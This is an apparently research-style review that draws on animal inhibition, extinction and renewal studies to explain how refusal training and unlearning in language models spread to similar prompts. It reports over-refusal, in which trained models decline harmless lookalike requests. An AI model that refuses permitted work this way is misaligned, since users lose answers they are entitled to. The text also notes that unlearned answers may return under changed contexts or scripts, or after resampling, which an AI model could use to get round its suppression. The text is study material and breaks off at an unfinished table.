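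Researchers also disagree about how inhibition combines with excitation, and Spence's subtraction is only one candidate. Jenkins and Harrison found that pigeons trained to tell neighboring tones apart pecked more narrowly around the rewarded tone than subtracting any plausible inhibitory gradient could explain. But Klein, in *Excitation, Inhibition, and Discrimination Learning in a Free-Operant Avoidance Situation*, found that the sum of the gradients from two groups of pigeons that had learned to avoid shocks matched the shape of a third group's gradient. In the ants, the product fit better than a sum.

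### Inhibited or merely ignored

Even a perfect U-shaped gradient might be explained without learned suppression. B. F. Skinner argued in 1938 that an animal merely loses the tendency to respond to an unrewarded stimulus, a tendency that had spread from the rewarded one. The bottom of the U would then be a neutral stimulus, and the sides would be stimuli for which the animal has lost less of that tendency. Brown (1966), in *Conditioned Inhibition and Excitation in Operant Discrimination Learning*, distinguishes two rules. An animal might have learned to respond to the rewarded stimulus and otherwise not respond, or it might also have learned not to respond to the unrewarded one. Both rules produce the same behavior as long as the stimuli appear one at a time.

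Ivan Pavlov's laboratory tested learned suppression by presenting two stimuli together, a method psychologists now call a summation test. In an experiment by Babkin that Brown retells, a dog had learned to salivate to a metronome that signaled food, but not when a whistle accompanied it. The dog had separately learned that a touch on the skin signaled acid in the mouth. Touch alone produced eight drops of saliva in a minute. Touch with the whistle, a combination the dog had never encountered, produced less than one drop. Five minutes later, touch alone produced 11 drops. The whistle actively suppressed salivation, even to a signal it had never been paired with in training.

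Brown points out that the touch was still fully effective by itself, which counts against Skinner's objection that the unrewarded trials might have weakened salivation to everything. In a similar test with Brown's own pigeons, a tone that had signaled "don't peck" with one color of disc also reduced pecking at another color.

A summation test can detect suppression even when a gradient does not. Young describes a 1971 study in which Davis taught pigeons to peck at a green disc but not at a vertical line, then laid lines at various angles over the green. The lines suppressed pecking in every bird, but only one bird's pecking formed a U-shaped gradient across the angles. In the other birds, inhibition had apparently spread to all the angles.

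A retardation test measures how quickly an animal learns to respond to a suspected inhibitor once food or shock follows it. An inhibitor should take longer to draw a response than a new stimulus does, because the new learning first has to overcome the old. This test is not enough on its own, as *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* (Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) explains, because an animal that has met a tone many times without consequence tends to stop attending to it and will then also learn slowly about it. Such a tone usually fails the summation test, because it does nothing to counteract another signal. A stimulus that grabs attention could pass the summation test without being an inhibitor, by disrupting responding, but distraction would not make the stimulus harder to learn about. Psychologists therefore usually require both tests.

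Ignoring also extends further than inhibition. According to Liberal and colleagues, a signal that no shock is coming doesn't affect responses to a food signal, whereas an ignored stimulus is slow to become a signal for anything. The inhibitory effect of Babkin's whistle did carry over from food to acid, but food and acid produced the same response.

Liberal and colleagues found that people can learn to inhibit a response even if nothing unpleasant or rewarding happens during the suppression training. In their video game, colored lights could warn of an attacking spaceship. Some players first saw a red light seven times with no attack, each time next to a light of a new color. When red later predicted an attack, these players learned the connection more slowly than players who had seen red alone. In a second experiment, a light trained the same way also reduced players' responses to another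 light that did predict attacks, so it passed both tests for inhibition. Liberal and colleagues suggest that each new light made players expect something to happen, and that red came to signal that it would not.

### Extinction and renewal

Most unlearning starts from an answer the model already gives. The closest animal procedure is extinction, in which a researcher trains a response and then withholds the outcome until the response fades.

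Extinction spreads to similar stimuli to varying degrees. In *Generalization Gradients for Acquisition and Extinction in Human Contingency Learning*, people learned that a stimulus predicted an outcome, then went through extinction with a second stimulus, whose similarity to the first varied across five groups. When the first stimulus reappeared, their responses to it recovered to a different extent in each group.

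An extinguished response can return when the surroundings change, an effect called renewal. Researchers label renewal experiments with three letters, for the places where the animal learns the response, loses it and is tested. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020), Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues compared all three designs in 69 rats that had learned that a sound meant alcohol or sugar water. The places were chambers that differed in smell, floor and walls.

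| Design | Learning | Extinction | Test | Result in rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Chamber A | Chamber B | Chamber A | Clear renewal, with alcohol and with sugar |
| ABC | Chamber A | Chamber B | Chamber C | Some renewal, not quite significant even with both groups pooled |
| AAB | Chamber A | Chamber A | Chamber B | No renewal |

The AAB result is the least settled. Khoo and colleagues list 11 earlier AAB experiments with food or drug rewards, of which five found renewal and six did not. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) reports that AAB renewal is weaker than the other two kinds. Extinction seems to carry over better to new places when it happens where the animal first learned the response.

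*Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning* (Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit, 2016) reports a test of 46 students who played a doctor whose patient sometimes had stomach trouble after eating out. A certain food made the patient ill in one restaurant but not in a second (extinction). Most trials with that food began with a picture of a drink, for example coffee in the first restaurant and wine in the second. The students then predicted what the food would do in a third restaurant. Those who first saw the drink from the first restaurant predicted illness more often in the third restaurant than in the second (t(22) = 6.45). Those who saw the drink from the second restaurant showed no such renewal of the illness prediction. No group was tested in the third restaurant without a drink, so the first result could be due to the new place, the reminder, or both. The second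 result is clearer, because it shows that a reminder of extinction was enough to carry the suppression to a new place.

The context that controls extinction can be a small cue as well as a place. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, trained seven pigeons in a large arena with four arms, each with its own lighting and landmark. The birds learned to peck one of two pictures on a small touchscreen, then went through extinction in a different arm and with a different background color on the screen. In the test, the researchers restored either the original arm or the original color. The birds made an average of 7 unrewarded pecks when the arm was restored and 14 when the color was, so the color right next to the pictures had more control over their pecking than the whole arm around them. In a second experiment, the extinction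 color appeared on the screen that started each trial but vanished before the pictures came up. Restoring the original color then had no effect. Practice may account for part of that loss, because all the birds did this experiment second and renewal, the return of pecking after a change of context, had already been shrinking with repetition.

### Suppression or erasure

A change of chamber can bring an extinguished response back, which could not happen if extinction had erased the first learning. Many psychologists therefore conclude, as Bustamante and colleagues do, that extinction leaves the old association in place and adds a new one that suppresses it, mostly in the surroundings where extinction took place. Responses also return with time alone. Paskewitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats' extinguished fear grew steadily stronger over delays of up to 14 days. In another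 experiment, a safety signal suppressed fear less after 35 days than after one day, while the fear itself stayed intact.

Renewal proves only that some of the first learning survived, however. Paskewitz and colleagues make this precise with a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972. Each cue i that is present, including the surroundings, has a weight wᵢ, and the animal's prediction ŷ is their sum, or zero if the sum is negative. After each trial, every cue present shifts in proportion to the error:

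$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \lambda\,(y - \hat{y})$$

Here y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the speed of learning. The rule is gradient descent applied to a very small network. Suppose a tone has a weight of 1 after fear training in chamber A, and chamber B starts with a weight of 0. During extinction in B, the tone and the chamber lose the same amount on each trial, until the tone's weight is 0.5 and the chamber's is −0.5. The prediction is now zero, so learning stops. In a new chamber C, nothing offsets the tone's remaining 0.5, so the fear returns at half its original strength.

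The model also implies that extinction in several places should erase more of the fear. A second round in C halves the tone's weight to 0.25 and a third round in D halves it again to 0.125, so only an eighth of the fear would appear in a fifth chamber. In experiments, animals that went through extinction in three places showed less renewal than those that had it in one, which matches at least the direction of the prediction.

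The simple sum cannot explain every result. Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats had extinction with one cue in one place and a second cue in another. Swapping the places brought fear back, even though both places should have been equally good safety signals. The rats had evidently learned what each cue meant in each place. The first learning can also depend on context. At the start of extinction, before it could have had much effect, Khoo and colleagues' rats responded less to the sound if they were in a new chamber.

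A suppressed response that fails to recover is harder to interpret than one that recovers. The rats in the AAB design may have lost more of the original association, or their suppression may have carried over to the new chamber.

### Predictions for a suppressed model

If inhibition in models is broad and shallow, as in Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons, models should refuse many harmless requests, and refusals should decline only slowly as requests become less similar to the training prompts. If inhibition is narrower than the original learning, as in the ants, a model should still give a suppressed answer when a question differs somewhat from the prompts used to suppress it but falls within what the model first learned. If Weisman and Palmer's result applies to models, training on forget items alone will suppress answers almost indiscriminately, and a boundary will form only if the training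 also includes similar questions the model should answer. Suppression may be harder when a single added detail makes a harmless request harmful. A model might keep answering both versions, like the pigeons that kept pecking at both displays.

A developer could apply the summation test directly to a model by adding a phrase from the refused prompts to an unrelated question that the model normally answers. If the phrase has become an inhibitor, the model should become less likely to answer. If the model has only learned to disregard the phrase, adding it should change nothing. For a retardation test, the developer would teach the model the forgotten fact again. The model should learn it more slowly than a fact it never knew if there is inhibition, and faster if the original association survives. These effects could cancel out, so learning at the normal speed would not prove that the fact had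 been erased.

For a model, the context in renewal would be everything in the prompt besides the request itself, such as the language, script and format. Suppressed answers should return when this context changes, and most strongly when it matches the text from which the model first learned the fact. Suppression training in several contexts should weaken renewal, and a reminder of that training should reverse it. Peschken and colleagues' results suggest that features right next to the question will matter more than distant ones. Suppressed answers should not return through the passage of time alone, because a model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again.

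If an unlearned fact returns in another script, that would not by itself favor renewal, because a narrow generalization gradient would also predict it. A gradient predicts that recovery increases with a prompt's distance from the suppression training, while renewal predicts more recovery in the original setting than in a new setting equally far from that training.

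## Measuring a gradient in a language model

To draw a gradient for a language model, a researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between prompts and how to score replies. Pigeon experiments can use wavelength for distance and count pecks as responses, but language models have no ready-made equivalent of either. The researcher also needs a baseline, because the trained model's replies alone do not show what the training changed. Each of these choices can alter the shape of the curve, so the researcher should make them all before looking at any results.

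### Distance between prompts

The most direct method is to write prompts at increasing distances from an original, as Xue and colleagues did with the filing-cabinet request. Their instructions defined three levels of distance. Level 1 prompts had to keep every entity, event and action and could change only the words. Level 2 prompts could drop one of these elements, and level 3 prompts could drop any number. Level 1 therefore changes only the form, but levels 2 and 3 also change the content, so if refusals fall between levels 1 and 3, we can't tell which change caused it. The levels are also only ranked, and the steps between them may differ in size, so the curve's exact shape means little.

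Text-embedding similarity gives a number for any pair of prompts. A separate network, called a text encoder, turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researcher then computes the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it, so "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar embeddings, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grants that differ only in that one adds "very well" have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98.

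Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses cosines to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. An instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness had a cosine of 0.96 with an instruction to administer it. Part of the reason is that reversing an instruction often takes a single word, whereas restating it replaces nearly all of its words. In Frias's texts, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original (the words in both texts as a share of the words in either), while full restatements shared about 6%. Frias compared the two for 20 original sentences and nine encoder set-ups, and the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases.

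Encoders can still be sensitive to meaning despite that result. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Encoders also varied widely. Given a reversal and a paraphrase with equal word overlap, the best two ranked the paraphrase as more similar to the original 79% to 90% of the time, while the encoder in the audited software was near chance on a similar test.

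In a study of suppression, the ordinary cosine could rank requests in the wrong order. It would tend to place a harmless request that differs from a harmful one by a single word very close to it, and a full paraphrase of the harmful request far away. Even a model with ideal suppression would then seem to stop refusing too close to the original and start again further out. Frias's remedy is to write four variants of each original. Two keep its meaning and two change it, and in each case one variant uses similar words and the other uses different words. If word overlap with the original is the same whether or not the meaning changes, a researcher can measure the effects of wording and meaning separately. Frias had only ten pairs of each kind per task, all of them short instructions, so the design is more valuable than the exact figures.

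*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured distances between subjects instead of prompts. The paper took 584 topics from a set of questions about biological weapons, used a search system to find the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each, and generated questions about those articles. An article's rank in the search results can serve as its distance from the topic. This rank is easy to read, but the same gap in rank doesn't always reflect the same difference in relatedness. Influenza has so many closely related articles that the 400th may still be relevant, whereas results for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off topic by the 50th. Ambiguous names can also put unrelated articles near the top. The closest match for the herbicide Agent Orange was an album of the same name.

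Rinberg and colleagues checked the ranking by asking people which of two articles was more closely related to a topic. People agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one article was in the top ten and the other was far down the list. When both were far down, agreement fell to about chance. Ranks are therefore better for comparing broad bands of distance than single steps. The search system ranks articles by cosine similarity, so weaknesses in the embeddings also affect the ranks. When Rinberg and colleagues plotted the same results against rank and cosine, the order of the unlearning methods stayed the same, but the gap between the original questions and their nearest neighbors looked larger by rank.

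Having many targets can also distort the curve. The same article can turn up in the results for several topics, and the average question appears at about eight different distances. Rinberg and colleagues count it at each of them. But the models they tested had unlearned the whole field at once, so an article far from anthrax might be very close to smallpox. Worse performance on its questions would then make suppression at the far end of the curve look stronger than it is. Counting each question only at its distance from the nearest target, an option they mention, would avoid this.

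Researchers can also measure the distance between two inputs by comparing the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. This measure comes closest to Shepard's psychological distance, and it also works for translations that share no words. But two hidden states may be similar for reasons unrelated to the fact in question, such as the format of the prompt.

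*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an unlearning benchmark covering 174 pairs of language and script, deals with this by using a margin. The margin is the similarity between a question and its translation, minus the similarity between that question and the closest other question in the second language. For example, similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 give a margin of 0.05, while 0.70 and 0.40 give 0.30, so the second pair of languages is better aligned despite its lower raw similarity. Another option is to compare how training on each prompt would change the weights, which is closer to the cause of any spread.

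Each of these measures relies on a hypothesis about which similarities matter to the model, even when its distances look plausible. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) found that the cosine between sentence embeddings did not predict how well the embeddings performed on language tasks. Cosine gives no special weight to the combinations of numbers in an embedding that carry the relevant information.

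### Direction and circularity

Generalization between two stimuli may be stronger in one direction than the other, which cosine similarity can't show because it is symmetric. The dog experiments with cocaine and explosives gave only suggestive evidence of this asymmetry. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, Kosaki and Pearce (2015) tested generalization in both directions between the same two stimuli. Twelve rats learned to escape from a pool by swimming to platforms hidden beside black panels 50 centimeters wide, and another twelve learned with panels 100 centimeters wide. Kosaki and Pearce then removed the platforms and put one panel of each width on opposite walls. The rats trained with narrow panels spent more time beside the unfamiliar wide panel than beside the narrow one. The rats trained with wide panels divided their time almost equally, spending 31% beside the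 familiar panel and 28% beside the other.

Generalization from narrow to wide panels was also stronger with panels of 25 and 50 centimeters, and with 25 and 100. Kosaki and Pearce favor the explanation that the rats learned not to search beside the bare walls. A narrow panel is more like a bare wall than a wide one is, so more of this inhibition spreads to it. But they had no independent evidence that the bare walls had become inhibitory.

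Suppression in a model might likewise spread more easily from English to Swahili than from Swahili to English, so a researcher should train and test in both directions. Some measures allow for this asymmetry. Ranking articles by closeness is one example, since influenza may be the nearest neighbor of an obscure virus while hundreds of other articles are closer to influenza than that virus is. Skow and colleagues' margin can also change with direction, because the competing question always comes from the second language.

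Choosing a distance measure after seeing the results makes the evidence for a gradient circular. At the extreme, a researcher could define the distance between two prompts as the difference in their refusal rates, and every model would then show a perfect gradient. Trying ten distance measures and picking the one that gives the smoothest curve is a milder version of the same mistake.

Circularity can be harder to spot when the distance comes from the trained model. Xue and colleagues compared hidden states in a model they had already trained to refuse, and found that the harmless prompts it rejected were closer than the ones it accepted to sanitized versions of its harmful training prompts. This similarity may explain the refusals, but refusal training could also have pulled together the hidden states of all the prompts the model refuses, making the similarity partly a result of the refusals.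 Skow and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring similarity before unlearning and only on facts outside the forget set.

A distance measure tuned on one set of prompts also needs testing on prompts that someone else wrote. Frias combined cosine with word overlap to detect changes of meaning, and got a balanced accuracy of 75% on one collection of texts but 53% on a separately written one, where guessing would give 50%.

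There may be no single best distance. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* reports that some people's responses followed the physical differences between stimuli, while other people's followed the differences they perceived. In one experiment, 27.5% of people were in the physical group and 12.5% in the perceptual group. In a second experiment, the figures were 27.5% and 45%. Different models might also respond to different kinds of similarity, so it makes sense to test two or three distances, as long as the researcher names them in advance and reports them all.

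### Scoring the response

The simplest measure of refusal is the refusal rate, the share of prompts a model declines. Xue and colleagues counted replies that contained phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it can miss a reply that leaves out the important part without saying so. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer, through partial and standard refusals, to a reply that rejects even safe related requests.

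Refusal probability is how likely a model is to refuse a particular prompt. A researcher can estimate it by sampling many replies, or by adding up the probabilities the model gives to a list of refusals. If the model instead always gives its most probable reply, a small rise in refusal probability, from 45% to 55%, can change the result from never refusing to always refusing. Yes-or-no answers also steepened people's gradients, and Lee and colleagues used ratings in their second experiment to keep responses away from the ends of the scale.

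Even probabilities can give a misleading picture of how strongly training has acted. Log-odds are often more informative:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rise of 4 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 55. For a prompt with a 2% chance of refusal, this raises the chance to just over 50%. The same rise changes the probability of refusal by very different amounts on other prompts.

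| Refusal before training | Refusal after a rise of 4 in log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53% | 51 |
| 50% | 98% | 48 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Suppose the 2% prompt resembles the harmful training prompts and the 0.01% prompt asks for a cookie recipe. Training raised the log-odds of refusal equally for both, but the refusal rate after training would be 53% for the first and 0.5% for the second, which looks like a steep gradient. A user who wants the recipe would be refused only once in 200 tries. A study of gradients should report both percentages, which describe the effect on users, and log-odds, which better measure how far the training itself spreads.

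Researchers often measure unlearning by answer accuracy. This is easy to understand, but on a multiple-choice test, a model that has lost a fact can still guess the answer. With four options, guessing can score above or below 25% if the model favors certain letters and the correct answers are unevenly distributed. In Rinberg and colleagues' questions, C is correct 44% of the time and A only 10%. They point out that this imbalance affects the models before and after unlearning alike, so it should not distort the difference between their scores. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change how the model guesses. A damaged model would score 44% if it always chose C and 10% if it always chose A, whatever facts it retained.

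Measuring the likelihood of the forgotten answer can detect smaller changes, since the likelihood may fall a long way before the model starts giving a different answer. Skow and colleagues give the model a question followed by the correct answer, record the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it, and adjust for the answer's length. This measure can overstate forgetting, because a model may reveal the fact in words the researcher didn't score.

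Free-form answers reveal such leaks, but someone has to grade them. Skow and colleagues used another language model as the grader and compared its judgments with a person's on 192 facts. The two agreed well about full disclosure. However, the grading model's estimate of how often an answer disclosed anything at all was 11 percentage points lower than the person's, so it probably missed many partial leaks.

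### The model before training

A curve that slopes after training may already have sloped before it. Xue and colleagues measured how often a Llama 2 chat model refused the sanitized requests and their rewrites, both before and after training. The model already refused some of them before training. The rises in the table come from their published rates for training that gave refusals a weight α of 0.2.

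| | Sanitized request | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal before training | 22.2% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| Refusal after training | 66.9% | 66.1% | 62.3% | 31.7% |
| Rise in percentage points | 44.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 28.5 |
| Rise in log-odds | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

After training, the model refuses less than half as often at level 3 as on the sanitized requests. The rise in refusals from training is only about a third smaller at level 3 when measured in percentage points, and no smaller when measured in log-odds. The log-odds result is uncertain, because 3.2% is only about eight refusals and the log-odds of an average differ from the average log-odds of the prompts. Still, there is no clear sign that the training acted less strongly on the more distant rewrites. In an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused any of the prompts at first, the rise in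 log-odds shrank a little, from 4.2 to 3.7.

Rinberg and colleagues build the earlier model into their definition of the ripple effect, the average loss of performance on concepts at a given distance from the target:

$$\text{ripple}(x) = \text{mean of } \bigl[U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\bigr] \text{ over all concepts } c' \text{ at distance } x$$

Here U is a measure of performance such as accuracy, θ is the original model and θ′ is the unlearned one. Suppose that accuracy on three concepts at distance 1 drops from 80% to 50%, from 75% to 55% and from 85% to 75%. The losses are 30, 20 and 10 points, so the ripple effect, which is their average, is 20. If accuracy on three concepts at distance 10 goes from 90% to 78%, from 70% to 76% and from 80% to 80%, the losses are 12, −6 and 0, and the ripple effect is 2. One of these distant concepts still lost 12 points, so a small average does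 not rule out an important loss.

### A model that never saw the data

The ripple effect includes losses that retraining without the forget set would also have caused. Suppose accuracy on a neighboring concept falls from 80% to 60%, but a retrained model would score 70%. The ripple effect is 20 points, of which only 10 are collateral forgetting. Without a retrained model, a researcher can't tell how much of the drop is collateral forgetting.

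Skow and colleagues could afford retrained models because they taught small models invented facts, mostly about fictitious authors, and could repeat that fine-tuning without the facts to be forgotten. They compare three models to calculate residual access:

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Each p is the average likelihood of the correct answers. The subscript FT stands for the model fine-tuned on everything, O for the one that never saw the forget set, and U for the unlearned one. An R of 1 means unlearning has had no effect, and an R of 0 means the unlearned model matches the one that never saw the forget set.

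Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the correct answers a likelihood of 0.80 in English, while the retrained model gives them 0.10 because it can guess a little from the questions. Unlearning lowers the fine-tuned model's likelihood to 0.17, so R = 0.07/0.70 = 0.10. In Swahili, the likelihoods are 0.40 for the fine-tuned model, 0.05 for the retrained model and 0.19 after unlearning, so R = 0.14/0.35 = 0.40. After unlearning, the answers are about equally likely in both languages, but the model has kept four times as large a share of its original access in Swahili as in English.

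R can also be negative. If unlearning lowered the English likelihood to 0.03, R would be −0.10, and the model would assign the right answers a lower likelihood than a model never trained on them. R is unreliable where the original model learned little. If fine-tuning raised the likelihood in some language only from 0.05 to 0.07, a measurement error of 0.01 would change R by 0.5. A researcher should therefore set a minimum for how well the original model must have learned a fact before including it in the measurement.

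### Equal suppression of the trained items

Comparing two training methods is fair only if both have suppressed the trained items to the same degree. Suppose one method removes 60% of the targeted knowledge and 5% of the neighboring knowledge, and another removes 95% and 12%. The first may have removed less neighboring knowledge because its training stopped earlier, not because it is more precise.

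Skow and colleagues save versions of the model at short intervals during unlearning. They keep the first version that closes at least 95% of the gap to the retrained model on average across the languages used for unlearning, and at least 90% in each one. They measure residual access in other languages only after choosing it. The stopping point matters because the side effects of unlearning don't always grow steadily. Among the methods Rinberg and colleagues followed over time, one kept lowering accuracy, while another caused a sharp early drop and then a partial recovery.

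Refusal training needs the same precaution. When Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama 3 model on refusals alone, it refused 100% of the sanitized requests and 96% of the level 3 rewrites. With α at 0.2, it refused 71% and 45%. The refusals-only curve is nearly flat only because it is close to the 100% ceiling. If a model refuses all of 250 prompts, its true refusal rate could still be anywhere from about 99% to 100%, which is a very wide range in log-odds. Dividing each curve by its peak, as psychologists often do, cannot recover differences hidden by the ceiling.

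Chance also affects the results of training. Skow and colleagues repeated unlearning with the same data in five different orders. For each order, they ranked sets of three training languages by how much of the unlearned material remained accessible in other languages. The typical correlation between two rankings ranged from 0.20 to 0.89, depending on the model and the group of languages. A small difference between two curves that each come from a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

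### Smooth averages from abrupt steps

The average refusal rate can fall gradually with distance even when the model's refusal of each individual request ends abruptly. Suppose a researcher takes ten harmful requests and rewrites each at distances from 1 to 10. The model always refuses the first request at distance 1 and never beyond it, the second up to distance 2, and so on. The average refusal rate then falls in a straight line, from 100% at distance 1 to 90% at distance 2 and 10% at distance 10.

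Psychologists know this problem from learning curves. William Estes warned in the 1950s that very different individual curves can produce the same average, and *Slow or sudden* traces the concern back to the 1930s. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times, so their average improved gradually. When Smith and Ell aligned the curves at each learner's jump, the abrupt change reappeared. They found the same pattern in people learning to sort images by a rule. Accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next.

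A researcher can run the equivalent check on a model by lining up each request's rewrites at the distance where refusal stops. Average refusal should then drop sharply if the individual curves are steps, and slowly if they are gradual. The researcher can also sample each prompt many times to estimate its refusal probability. Where the average is 50%, most prompts would be near 0% or 100% if the curves are steps, and near 50% if they share a gradual decline.

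Lining up the curves can exaggerate a step. Smith and Ell placed each person's jump at the first block of a long run with at least 83% correct. The block just before the run therefore had to fall below 83%, even if only by bad luck. Their simulations showed that this hardly mattered for people who went from about 55% to 96%, but it could matter for a smaller change. With a model, a researcher can avoid the problem by using half of the sampled replies to locate the step and the other half to draw the curve.

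The difference also affects security. If the refusal rate averages 50% because the model always refuses half the prompts, a user whose prompt is in that half will not get an answer by asking again. If the model instead refuses each prompt half the time, a user who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting an answer.

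## Why training on one prompt changes the answer to another

Refusal training and unlearning adjust weights that a model also uses for other prompts. How much training on one prompt changes the answer to another depends mainly on how far the two prompts rely on the same weights in the same way. Researchers can write this overlap as an equation and estimate it.

### The learning-dynamics equation

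Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how each training step on one example changes a model's predictions on others. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. After one small step on prompt x with the wanted reply y, the log-probabilities at another prompt x′ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

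π stands for the model's probabilities and η is the step size. The last factor, G, is the error on the training prompt, which is the probability the model gave each token minus the probability it should have given. It shrinks toward zero as the model learns the reply, so further training on a prompt the model already refuses has little effect on its answer to any prompt.

K is the kernel, which measures the overlap between the two prompts' gradients. A prompt's gradient lists how strongly each weight affects that prompt's scores. The kernel multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the products. It is large and positive if the same weights push both prompts' scores in the same direction, near zero if the prompts depend on different weights, and negative if the shared weights push the scores in opposite directions.

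The remaining factor, A, converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, and depends on how confident the model already was at x′. The equation follows because the training step moves the weights along the gradient of x, and the scores at x′ change with the weights according to their own gradient. The equation leaves out terms in η², so it is reliable only for small steps.

The equation becomes simpler if a model can only refuse or answer. It then needs a single score z, the log-odds of refusal. If p(x) is the probability that the model refuses the harmful prompt x, one step of refusal training on x changes the log-odds at x′ by

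$$\Delta z(x') \approx \eta\,K(x',x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)$$

The table shows calculations for an invented model that has three weights and initially has a 10% chance of refusing the training prompt. The training step size is 0.1.

| Prompt | Gradient | Kernel with the training prompt | Rise in log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompt | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.45 |
| Harmless prompt that looks similar | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0.36 |
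| Cookie recipe | (0, 0.2, 2) | 0.2 | 0.018 |

The step raises the chance of refusing the training prompt from 10% to about 15%. The log-odds of refusing the similar-looking prompt rise by 80% as much, even though the user wants something harmless, because the model's answers to both prompts depend heavily on the first weight. Log-odds measure the spread of training better than refusal rates do because the simplified equation no longer contains the factor A.

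The kernel between two prompts is the same in both directions, but its effects can differ. Suppose the kernel is 4 between prompts A and B, 10 between A and itself, and 5 between B and itself. Training on A until its log-odds of refusal rise by 4 raises B's by 1.6. Training on B until its log-odds rise by 4 raises A's by 3.2. A symmetric kernel can therefore produce one-sided generalization like that of Kosaki and Pearce's rats.

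A real reply has many tokens, so Ren treats the prompt plus the reply so far as the input for each token. This leaves the equation almost unchanged. During this kind of training, the reply so far comes from the dataset, but in actual use the model generates it.

The kernel depends on the weights, so training can change it. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that the kernel stays nearly fixed in very wide networks trained with small step sizes. It also reports that Ren and Sutherland found one input's relative influence on others to be roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning. Under those conditions, the effects of many steps add up, and a kernel measured before training should show where suppression will spread.

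### Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes

Lu and colleagues used the equation to explain over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on their mixture of ordinary examples and refusals. The trained models gave safe replies to 72%, 95% and 93% of harmful prompts, respectively, but also refused 27%, 34% and 21% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together during training.

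Lu and colleagues also tracked the refusal probability of three prompts, which asked how to terminate people the user doesn't like, how to eliminate jobs at the user's company, and what happens when a hurricane forms. In all three models, the probabilities for the first two prompts rose and fell together. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the refusal probability for the hurricane prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, although the model's general abilities held up. This model's refusal probability on 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply, so the effect was not limited to the hurricane prompt. In the two larger models, the refusal probability for the hurricane prompt barely moved, so the spread to ordinary prompts may be mostly a problem of small models.

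Lu and colleagues estimated the kernel for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts to see whether it could explain these results. The kernel between harmful prompts and lookalikes was particularly high and fairly stable throughout training. They trace this overlap to pretraining, and refusal training did not create or reduce it.

This measurement is approximate. The full kernel has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so Lu and colleagues used only the highest-scoring tokens at the start of the reply and the gradients of part of the network. They then reduced the entries to one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. Squaring removes the signs, so this number measures how strongly two prompts affect each other but not whether training on one makes the model more or less likely to refuse the other. The harmful prompts and the lookalikes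 also came from the same collection, while the ordinary prompts came from another, so a shared style may account for some of the overlap.

Changing the kernel is a stronger test than observing it. Before refusal training, Lu and colleagues added a short stage of contrastive learning, which moves a model's hidden states closer together for examples of the same kind and further apart for examples of different kinds. This stage used 500 harmful prompts and 250 lookalikes, changed the network only up to a middle layer, and took less than a minute. The kernel between harmful prompts and lookalikes fell substantially, while other kernels changed only slightly. After refusal training, the small model became more likely to refuse harmful prompts but not lookalikes or ordinary prompts.

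The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training and with a version that added the same 250 lookalikes, paired with helpful replies, to the training data. The first figure in each cell is the share of lookalikes answered, averaged over four benchmarks not used in training. The second is the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply.

| Model | Ordinary refusal training | With lookalikes added to the data | With contrastive learning first |
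|---|---|---|---|
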